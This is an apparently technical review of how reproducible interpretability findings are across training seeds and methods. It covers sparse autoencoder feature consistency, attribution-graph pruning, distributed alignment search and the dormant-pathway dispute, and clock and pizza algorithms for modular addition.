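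A feature can therefore lack a match in another dictionary because one dictionary is larger. If one group finds an "Einstein" feature in model A using a dictionary of 49,152 features, and another finds only a "scientist" feature in model B using a dictionary of 3,072, the two models may still represent Einstein in the same way.

### Readable features in an untrained network

A clear description is weak evidence that a feature belongs to the model's learned mechanism. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, then tested whether it could use the descriptions to recognise where the features were active.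 In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. The scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

The random networks have learned nothing, but they still turn the same word into similar activity each time. Their features could therefore be easy to describe because each was active on a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely a feature's activity spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, while features in random networks remained active on only one or a few tokens.

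The same control, a random network, would be useful for testing consistency. Autoencoders trained from any seed should easily learn a feature that tracks one common word, whether or not the network has learned anything. If two autoencoders trained on a random network also shared 40% of their features, that level of agreement on the trained network would be little evidence about its mechanism.

### Repairs and their costs

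In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal autoencoders, which require every feature direction to be a weighted average of real activity vectors. This limits how much the random start can affect the features. Song and colleagues point out that the restriction may reduce representational power. In the coloured-shape example, such a dictionary could not contain a pure "red" direction, because every red example also has a shape.

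Weight regularisation is simpler, since it only adds a penalty on large weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied it to TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia-70M. The share of live features that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%.

Their baseline is surprisingly low. Lim and colleagues got the 64% in the table from the same layer of the same model, without any such penalty. The criteria differ, but even by decoder cosine alone, fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's unregularised features had a match. Differences in dictionary size and training length may explain part of the gap. Among features that Lim and colleagues could classify as clearly stable or unstable, longer training raised the stable share from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

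| Study | Model | Features | Criterion for a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | encoder and decoder, one-to-one | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | encoder and decoder, one-to-one | 42% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | equal sizes | decoder, best match | 94% |
| Lim and colleagues, $k=64$ | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | decoder, best match in both other runs | 64% |
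| Jedryszek and Crook, no penalty | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | encoder and decoder, one-to-one | under 2% of live features |
| Jedryszek and Crook, with penalty | Pythia-70M | 1,699 live | encoder and decoder, one-to-one | about 35% of live features |

At $k=40$, the regularisation penalty reduced the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. If 35% of these were shared between runs, that would be about 600 features, compared with at most 330 without the penalty, so it seems to do more than delete unstable features. But smaller dictionaries are more consistent even without regularisation. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a plain dictionary of about 1,500 features would learn much the same ones, but leave that comparison to future work.

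The surviving features were also harder to describe. All 300 sampled features from the plain dictionary received a valid description, but only 185 of 300 from the regularised one did. This affects the other reported benefit, improved steering. Jedryszek and Crook added a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model was writing and had a language model judge whether the text moved towards the described concept. Among features with valid descriptions, the success rate was 6.3% for the plain dictionary and 13.0% for the regularised one. The regularised dictionary's rate falls to 8.0% if features without a valid description are counted as failures.

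Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely, preferably broken down by feature frequency, and to consider it when choosing settings. This requires at least one extra training run for every dictionary, and several for every setting under comparison. Their score of 0.80 is an average cosine, so it can't be compared directly with the shares in the table. Features with high cosine similarity seem to have similar meanings. For the 83% of matched pairs with a cosine above 0.58, a language model rated the similarity of the features' descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

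A low consistency score doesn't always mean the features are wrong. Song and colleagues also generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained dictionaries of 160 features on it. The known features had an average cosine of 0.95 with their best matches in a dictionary, but the average between two dictionaries was only 0.77. The second average includes the 80 spare features, which have nothing definite to represent. With 800 known features and dictionaries of only 80, the averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60 respectively. Reporting consistency is sensible, but maximising it would favour small dictionaries of frequent features over rare features that may matter for a particular behaviour.

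### Graphs built from features

Features can also serve as the nodes of a circuit. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. The features usually come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output instead of reconstructing their input. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it with two thresholds, one for the share of total influence that the remaining nodes must account for and one for the share that the remaining edges must account for.

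Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned graphs for short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with nine pairs of thresholds. On average, two prunings of the same graph had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. The stability score of an edge is the share of the $B$ prunings that keep it:

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\big[e \in E^{(b)}\big].$$

The consensus circuit contains only edges with $s(e)=1$. If each pruning removed everything the previous one did and more, the consensus would be the smallest pruned circuit and would add no information. Parekh therefore combined strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and loose node thresholds with strict edge thresholds.

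The consensus had about a fortieth as many edges as the union of all prunings. Parekh reports that it retained 81% of the influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama, and defines this share as the summed absolute weight of the retained edges divided by that of the whole graph. The results don't fit this definition, because a random fortieth of the union's edges should hold about a fortieth of its weight, yet random selections of that size scored at least as high as the consensus on 13 of Gemma's 50 prompts. The published scores must measure something else, so they are poor evidence that the consensus carries most of the computation.

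The patching test is more convincing. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activity of the core's nodes with their values from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards the other answer as replacing every node in the union did. Replacing the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far.

All nine prunings start from the same graph and the same set of features, so the stability score does not measure the effect of changing the extractor's seed. An edge can reappear under a new seed only if the features at both of its ends do. If features reappear independently, each with a 64% chance, both features will reappear for about 41% of edges. With a 30% chance, that falls to 9%. Influential features may reappear more often than average, but testing that requires a second set of transcoders.

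### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition breaks down the model's weights instead of its activity. It expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces $U_cV_c^\top$, each of which reads activity along the direction $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) extracts only the pieces that a model needs for chosen inputs and leaves the rest in one large remainder.

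They compared two seeds on a small four-block transformer with two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". The reading directions were highly similar across seeds. The writing directions agreed less in the query and key matrices, which can shift together without changing what the head attends to. For full decompositions of the same model, best-match cosines averaged only 0.48 for writing directions and 0.51 for reading directions.

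The agreement may be higher partly because the target was narrow. Two three-token prompts with the same first word produce at most five distinct activity vectors at any site, so there are few directions for the pieces to read. Vigouroux and Sharkey compared the agreement with that of an untrained decomposition, which isn't limited to those directions. Pieces extracted for two unrelated prompts would be a stricter baseline.

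They also extracted the pieces for each prompt separately. Of the 77 pieces in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the single-prompt decompositions. But the full decomposition uses 1,708 pieces on the same two prompts. Pieces that are always active together on the chosen inputs can merge into one, so the description depends on which inputs are chosen, much as features depend on dictionary size.

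An editing experiment gives better evidence that the pieces do what they seem to do. In a larger, 12-block model, Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of pieces, each with one piece for the "numpy" prompt and one for the "pandas" prompt, and swapped the writing directions within each pair. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed.

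Disagreement between seeds can also be harmless here. If a mechanism needs several pieces in one matrix, only their sum matters, and different runs can split that sum differently.

### Matching features across models

Separately trained models have different axes, so researchers match their features by how strongly their activity correlates on the same text, as they do with neurons, rather than by cosine similarity. Lim and colleagues' correlations show that the two measures largely agree within one model, so activity correlation is a reasonable substitute for cosine similarity. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lan and others, which found that different language models have similar feature spaces, especially in the middle layers.

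The share of features that match between sparse autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds is a practical ceiling for comparisons between two models. If that share is 42%, a 40% match between two models is not evidence that they differ. One could estimate a floor by matching the first model's features to those of a randomised copy of the second, since features for single words should correlate in any two networks that process the same text.

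A jointly trained dictionary avoids matching altogether. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced this approach in 2024 under the name crosscoders. One encoder reads the activity $h_A$ and $h_B$ of both models and produces a single list of feature activities $z$, and each model has its own decoder. A typical loss is

$$\lVert h_A - D_A z\rVert^2 + \lVert h_B - D_B z\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\big),$$

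where $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the two decoder directions of feature $i$. If both are long, the feature counts as common to the models. If one is close to zero, it belongs to the other model alone.

This training can impose common features as well as find them. Suppose each model has a direction that is active on French text. One common feature incurs the same penalty in this loss as two separate ones, but takes up one place in the dictionary instead of two. In a TopK version, it also uses only one of the $k$ active places. Training therefore favours merging any two features that are active on the same text, even if one model uses its feature to choose the next word and the other barely uses its own. A joint dictionary for a trained model and a randomised copy of it would show how many common features arise this way, since the copy has no learned mechanism to share.

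## Are subspaces steadier than single features?

When a feature has no match in a second autoencoder, the second autoencoder may have failed to capture that part of the model's activity, or it may represent the same part with different directions. In the second case, the features differ but span the same subspace.

Suppose some of a model's activity varies within a plane. Run A learns the directions $a_1=(1,0)$ and $a_2=(0,1)$, and run B learns the same pair turned by 60 degrees, $b_1=(0.5,\,0.87)$ and $b_2=(-0.87,\,0.5)$. Both can reconstruct the activity vector $(1,3)$ exactly:

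$$(1,3) = 1.00\,a_1 + 3.00\,a_2 = 3.10\,b_1 + 0.63\,b_2.$$

In the best one-to-one pairing, each feature has a cosine of only 0.5 with its partner, below the usual cut-off of 0.7. But the squared cosines of the four possible pairs add up to 2, and dividing by the two dimensions gives a subspace overlap of 1, the highest possible score.

Real autoencoders have less freedom than this. For example, run B could not reconstruct $(1,0)$, because doing so would require a negative activity for $b_2$. Different seeds can learn different directions only where several choices work about equally well on the data.

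### 96 autoencoders for one layer

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. All saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their initial weights. For each feature of one run, with decoder direction $e_i$, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar direction:

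$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(e_i,\,e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big].$$

This reappearance probability averaged about 0.75, but few features were close to that. Roughly half were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. Another 8% to 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. Training on ten times as many tokens did not remove the unstable group, which levelled off at about 8%.

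The mean reappearance probability is also the expected share of features that match in a single new run, so it can be compared with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B. The two results need not conflict. Llama is a larger model, its autoencoders were trained on activations from an MLP block and had eight times as many features, and a feature counted as matched only if comparing encoders and comparing decoders gave the same partner. One-to-one pairing probably does not explain the gap, since Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same matched features with it. Dictionary size has no consistent effect. Quadrupling it at layer 7 lowered the unstable share from 8% to 5% in GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in Pythia-160M.

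They also ran a control on a GPT-2 with random weights, as the study by Heap and colleagues suggests. The stable share fell sharply over a wide range of cosine cut-offs, so agreement between seeds depends on what the model has learned, at least for this layer.

The unstable features mostly track the surface form of words. A typical one is described as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", whereas a stable feature might respond to phrases like "so as to". GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

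Unstable features also matter less to the model. Stable ones are active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared deleting a set of stable features with deleting four times as many unstable ones. Deleting the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction was put back into the model. These are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still matter on the few prompts where it is active.

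### How much would a random subspace capture?

To compare the space that each group of features occupies, Gerasimov and colleagues used the effective rank. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix of feature directions, and $q_k$ is each one's share of their sum, it is

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big).$$

The effective rank of a set of directions equals the number of dimensions if the directions fill them all evenly. In sets of equal size, the effective rank of unstable features was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, and that of stable features was about 80%. The unstable features are thus more concentrated, but they still occupy a very large subspace.

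Gerasimov and colleagues then took the $r$ leading directions of the unstable features in one run and measured how much of the variance of another run's unstable features these directions captured. It was about as much as the second run's own leading directions captured. They conclude that the runs produce different axes within a shared region.

The raw share of variance exaggerates the agreement, because a random subspace with 0.6 times the full number of dimensions already captures about 60% of the variance. The closeness of the two curves is better evidence, because if the two sets of directions were random and unrelated, each set's leading directions would fit that set better than the other. The most convincing test would use small ranks, since a random subspace with 77 dimensions, for example, would capture only 10% of the variance.

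A better-than-chance result would not show that the region is specific to the unstable features. All features lie mostly in directions along which the model's activity varies, so the leading directions of the *stable* features might capture much of the same variance. In a second experiment that bears on this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to identify unstable features by their direction, and it worked almost as well on another run as on the run it was trained on. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7. How good that is depends on the share of test features that were unstable. Labeling every feature unstable would score 0.18 if a tenth of them were unstable, but 0.67 if half were.

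An experiment with artificial data shows how shared subspaces could cause instability. The data had 32 dimensions and were built from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Still, the subspaces that autoencoders with different seeds learned for this group were more similar than expected by chance.

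A free choice of axes within the plane can't fully explain the 0.25. If four directions are spread evenly around a plane, every other direction in it is within a cosine of 0.7 of one of them, so any run that covered the plane well would match nearly everything. The learned features must point partly out of the plane or bunch together in one part of it. The model shows that crowding many features into few dimensions makes them hard to recover, but it is a poor example of two runs that find the same subspace and differ only in their choice of axes.

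### Averages built from unstable parts

A single direction can also be steadier than the features that produced it. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds vectors for steering a model away from toxic or sycophantic answers. It looks for pairs of autoencoder features in successive layers that are active together and point in similar directions, and keeps the 30 pairs most specific to the unwanted behaviour compared with a contrast set of prompts. The steering vector for each layer is the average direction of the features in those pairs.

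When they redrew the prompts for Gemma-2-2B twice, the two sets of edges had a Jaccard overlap of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors had cosines of 0.90 and 0.97. But Jaccard overlap and cosine are different scales. If two averages use equally many features, all at right angles, and the feature sets have a Jaccard overlap of $J$, the cosine between the averages is already

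$$\frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the reported feature overlaps.

| What changed | Behaviour | Edge overlap | Feature overlap | Vector cosine | Cosine from shared features alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prompt sets, redraws compared with each other | toxicity | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Same | sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Both prompt sets, redraws compared with the original | toxicity | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
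| Same | sycophancy | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Contrast prompts, redrawn from the same source | toxicity | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Same | sycophancy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Contrast prompts, replaced with general web text | toxicity | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Same | sycophancy | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

In seven of the eight rows, the vectors are more similar than their shared features explain, so the features they don't share must point in partly similar directions. The exception is toxicity in the first row, where the cosine of 0.90 is no higher than we would expect from the shared features. The two redraws also resemble each other more than either resembles the original, and the cosines of 0.90 and 0.97 both come from comparing the redraws with each other.

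When the sycophancy vector was extracted with new contrast prompts from the same source, its cosine with the original fell to 0.45, and its effect on sycophantic answers fell from 0.070 to 0.014. Comparing the toxicity and sycophancy vectors would help test whether the method distinguishes between behaviours. If their cosine were also high, the averaging would mostly be recovering a direction common to many behaviours.

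Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, study physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation, such as the one for heat flow. When they trained autoencoders from different seeds on the same network, matched features had an average cosine of only 0.35. That is little above chance, since the best match among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions would average about 0.26. Yet they conclude that causal localisation is stable, meaning that removing the feature that best tracks a physical quantity affects a similarly small part of space and time in each run.

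Their evidence is weak because they compared the features across autoencoder seeds but the localisation across separately trained networks. They report a standard deviation in localisation below 0.05 for four of six equations, but the table they cite lists values from 0.11 to 0.33, which may include differences between physical quantities. Localisation also provides little evidence about mechanism. In a network with a single output, removing a feature changes the output in proportion to the feature's activity at each point, so the "causal" footprint is the region where the feature is active, which the sparsity penalty keeps small for any seed.

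### Distributed alignment search

The subspaces so far come from directions that reconstruct activity well. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead looks for a subspace that plays a given part in a proposed algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe the method, which works as follows:

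1. Propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, for example "the first two objects are the same".
2. Choose a site in the network and a number of dimensions for the variable.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and apply the same rotation $R$ to the activity $h_b$ and $h_s$ at that site.
4. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base activity with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
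5. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives when its variable takes the source value, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If $P$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, the patched activity is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big((I-P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big).$$

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, or the share of swaps with the predicted output.

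A two-neuron example shows why the rotation is necessary. The network computes AND. It rotates the inputs $(x_1,x_2)$ by 20 degrees to get its two neurons, adds them, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. For the input $(0,1)$, the neurons are $-0.34$ and $0.94$. Copying the first neuron from a run on $(1,1)$ changes it to 0.60, and the result is $-0.26$, or "false". Under the algorithm, the output should be "true", because both inputs should now count as 1. Undoing the rotation before the swap separates the inputs again, and swapping the first input then gives 0.08, or "true".

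In a larger test, a network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal. DAS found subspaces for the two equality relations with a score of 1.00, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. On the same network, an alternative algorithm that stores the first object's identity scored about 0.5, which is chance. So with this restricted search, the score can be used to distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers.

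A perfect score may still leave the content of a subspace unclear. In a BERT language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace that seemed to encode whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". A second rotation split this subspace into parts that encoded the identity of each word, with a score of 0.98. The subspace therefore held the word identities from which the relation can be worked out. A similar attempt to split the subspace in the equality network failed.

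These scores are the best of three runs with different seeds. Geiger and colleagues do not compare the subspaces from the three runs, so we can't tell from their results whether DAS finds the same one each time. In the original method, the user chooses the size of the subspace, whereas a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it during training. Méloux and colleagues show with XOR networks that different subspaces can get good scores in small networks.

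### The dormant-pathway dispute

A fitted subspace can change the output through a route that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant.

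If we patch a run with $x=1$ using a run with $x=5$, along the direction halfway between the first two units, the hidden units change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$ and the output becomes $2\cdot 2+1=5$. Copying the third unit would give the same output, but here the third unit hasn't changed. Instead, the difference in the disconnected unit between the two runs has changed the dormant unit.

This can happen in the MLP layers of transformers. In GPT-2 small, each one maps 3,072 hidden numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. The next table shows patches on IOI that transfer the order of the two names. A removal of more than 100% means that, on average, the patched model scored the wrong name higher than the right one.

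| Patched activity at layer 8 | Logit difference removed | Prompts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Entire hidden activity of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction fitted in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction fitted in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

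Patching the whole MLP block slightly helps the model, but patching only one direction within it removes nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappears when the direction's disconnected part is removed. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect under the same test, so it is a much better candidate for a direction the model uses.

The paper acknowledges that the MLP block could instead contain two subspaces that both carry the order of the names but cancel each other out, so that patching only one would upset the balance. The whole block would have an effect close to zero under either interpretation, so patching alone can't decide between them. The paper considers cancellation implausible because its results suggest that such directions exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature.

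In a 2024 reply, Wu and others argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the reported cases to how the directions were trained and evaluated. The three-unit network supports the first point. Its hidden space can be rotated so that the "illusory" direction becomes the faithful one and the other two axes become a disconnected and dormant pair. The original paper concedes this for the toy case but argues that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activity of separate components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. Whether the label "illusion" is justified therefore depends partly on whether those components are real units of the mechanism or just a convenient way to divide it up.

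### Which direction the training objective selects

The most recent work in this dispute explains how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, consider a small change $\Delta$ in a model's state between two prompts. Let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to that state. To a first approximation, patching the whole state changes the output by $w\cdot\Delta$, and patching only along a unit direction $d$ changes it by

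$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can exceed the whole only if the rest push the output back. The largest effect comes from the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, that effect is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\Big)$$

times the effect of the whole. At a right angle, the whole has no effect but the halfway direction still does, which is the form of the dormant-pathway example.

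DAS usually fits a subspace with cross-entropy, which rewards larger effects until the desired answer is nearly certain. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the fitted direction changed the output 3.0 times as much as replacing the entire last state. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced cross-entropy with the squared distance from the whole input's effect. Across fourteen models, this change alone brought the subspace's effect close to that of the whole state. They recommend patching the whole state as a reference for every fitted subspace.

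In the IOI table, this check exposes the MLP direction as spurious. The residual-stream direction also shows an excess (140.7% against 123.6%), so an excess alone doesn't prove that a direction is spurious. The residual-stream case differs because the whole stream has a large effect of its own.

The more serious problem for comparing mechanisms is that the direction found depends on the objective. One researcher might use the average difference between positive and negative movie reviews ($\Delta$), and another the gradient ($w$). The formula gives a maximum effect of 3.14 times that of the whole state, which corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees between these two directions, or a cosine of only 0.19. By the same approximation, each has exactly the effect of the whole state. The direction with the maximum effect has a cosine of 0.77 with each. Three reasonable methods would therefore give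 three different directions for one model, and $\Delta$ and $w$ would not count as a match at a cut-off of 0.7.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS can use any learnable, invertible function in place of a rotation, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, sufficiently flexible functions of this kind can align any network with any algorithm.

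The argument needs two main premises. Different inputs must produce different activity at the chosen site, and for each possible output, some activity vector at that site must make the rest of the network give it. A flexible map can then identify the input from the activity, run the algorithm on it, and store the algorithm's variables in separate coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map produces activity that makes the network give the predicted answer. The map does the computation, while the network only encodes the inputs and turns activity into outputs. Sutter and colleagues report perfect scores on IOI even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

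Limiting the map to a rotation allows an alignment to fail. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. The search could not raise the score when the hidden layer was small, but it did when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as evidence that DAS can't build new behaviour from random structure. The increase suggests a weaker conclusion, that a rotation can do so only with a great deal of random structure to search. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Sutter and colleagues also observed that a linear map can sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy.

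Much of this freedom depends on the dimension of the subspace. Choosing an $s$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional state involves $s(d-s)$ adjustable numbers. That is 767 for one direction in a 768-dimensional state and 131,072 for the 256-dimensional subspace in BERT, which is a lot to fit to sentence pairs that differ in one word. A high score on new prompts is therefore much harder to get by accident with one direction than with a large subspace. For larger subspaces, the score should be compared with the score from the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. Repeating the search from several seeds would show whether it finds the same subspace, but the overlap would have to be well above the chance level of $s/d$, which is already a third for BERT.

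## What do small networks with known solutions show about sharing an algorithm?

A high alignment score is hard to interpret when nobody knows which other algorithms could have produced it. Researchers can write down several such algorithms for modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. On a clock face, for example, $p=12$ and $10+3=1$. The networks are small enough to test on every possible input. If two networks get every answer right, they can differ only in how they compute the answers.

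### Rotations on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for $p=113$. The network first memorised those pairs and only much later got the others right, a pattern known as grokking. The solution it ended up with has three steps:

1. Place each number on a circle, as $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ for a few whole numbers $k$, the key frequencies.
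2. Add the two angles $x=w_k a$ and $y=w_k b$ by multiplying these values, since $\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y=\cos(x+y)$, and do the same for the sine.
3. Give each candidate answer $c$ the logit $\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At $k=14$, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. At $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves separates it from the correct answer. The network used five frequencies, and the formula in step 3 explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else from the logits cut the loss by 70%.

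### What changes with the seed

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four other seeds. The formulas fitted all five networks, but with different frequencies:

| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

The ten pairs of runs have three frequencies in common in total. With 56 frequencies to choose from, chance predicts 2.8.

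Agreement should be at the chance level because modular addition is symmetric. Multiplying every number by 5 (modulo 113) keeps correct sums correct but turns a wave of frequency 14 into one of frequency 70, which is equivalent to 43 because $70+43=113$. Since 113 is prime, multiplying by a suitable number can turn any frequency into any other. If the initial weights and the training pairs are random, training is therefore equally likely to produce each frequency. A frequency's number is as arbitrary as an attention head's number, so a difference in frequency between two networks is not evidence that they use different algorithms.

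A measure built on one network's solution can fail on another network. Nanda and colleagues tracked the circuit's formation by removing the key frequencies during training and measuring the loss. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the setting where this kind of measure works most completely. But a measure tied to frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 would miss the whole circuit in seed 2. Nanda and colleagues' general version tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest effect, so it depends on the family of solutions rather than one network's frequencies.

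Periodic representations also appear in other kinds of networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to turn pictures of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, into a picture of their sum. The generator's attention layer carried separate waves for $a$ and $b$, and its MLP contained the products of those waves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular structure "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition.

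### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a circle can support more than one way of adding. They named Nanda and colleagues' solution the clock, because it adds the two angles. Their alternative, the pizza, takes the midpoint of the two points:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

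On a clock face with $w=30°$, the number 10 lies at 300° and 3 lies at 90°. The clock algorithm adds the angles and gets 390°, or 30°, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint $(0.25,\,0.07)$, which lies at 15°, and doubles that angle to get 30°.

The doubling needs only absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. In this example, the approximation gives 27° instead of 30°, still closest to 1. The clock needs a multiplication, which attention can supply. The resulting logits are

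$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The pizza is thus less certain when the two numbers lie far apart on the circle:

| Sum | Clock: correct logit | Clock: lead over best wrong answer | Pizza: correct logit | Pizza: lead over best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
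| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and contains no information about the sum. A trained pizza network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8% and was zero for particular values of $a-b$.

Two measures distinguish the solutions. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine between the gradients of a logit with respect to the two embeddings. It is 1 for a pizza, which uses only the sum of the embeddings. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same $a-b$, divided by their spread across all pairs. It is low when the logit depends mainly on $a-b$. For $p=59$, a transformer with constant attention had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance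 of 0.17, while one with ordinary attention had 0.33 and 0.85.

The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the first network's logits once a single circle was isolated. The clock formula still explained 75%, so a fairly good fit to one formula doesn't rule out the other.

To find out how architecture affects the choice, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention $M$ with constant attention $J$:

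$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J.$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the trained networks shifted from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed a higher $\alpha$ to make the shift. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention.

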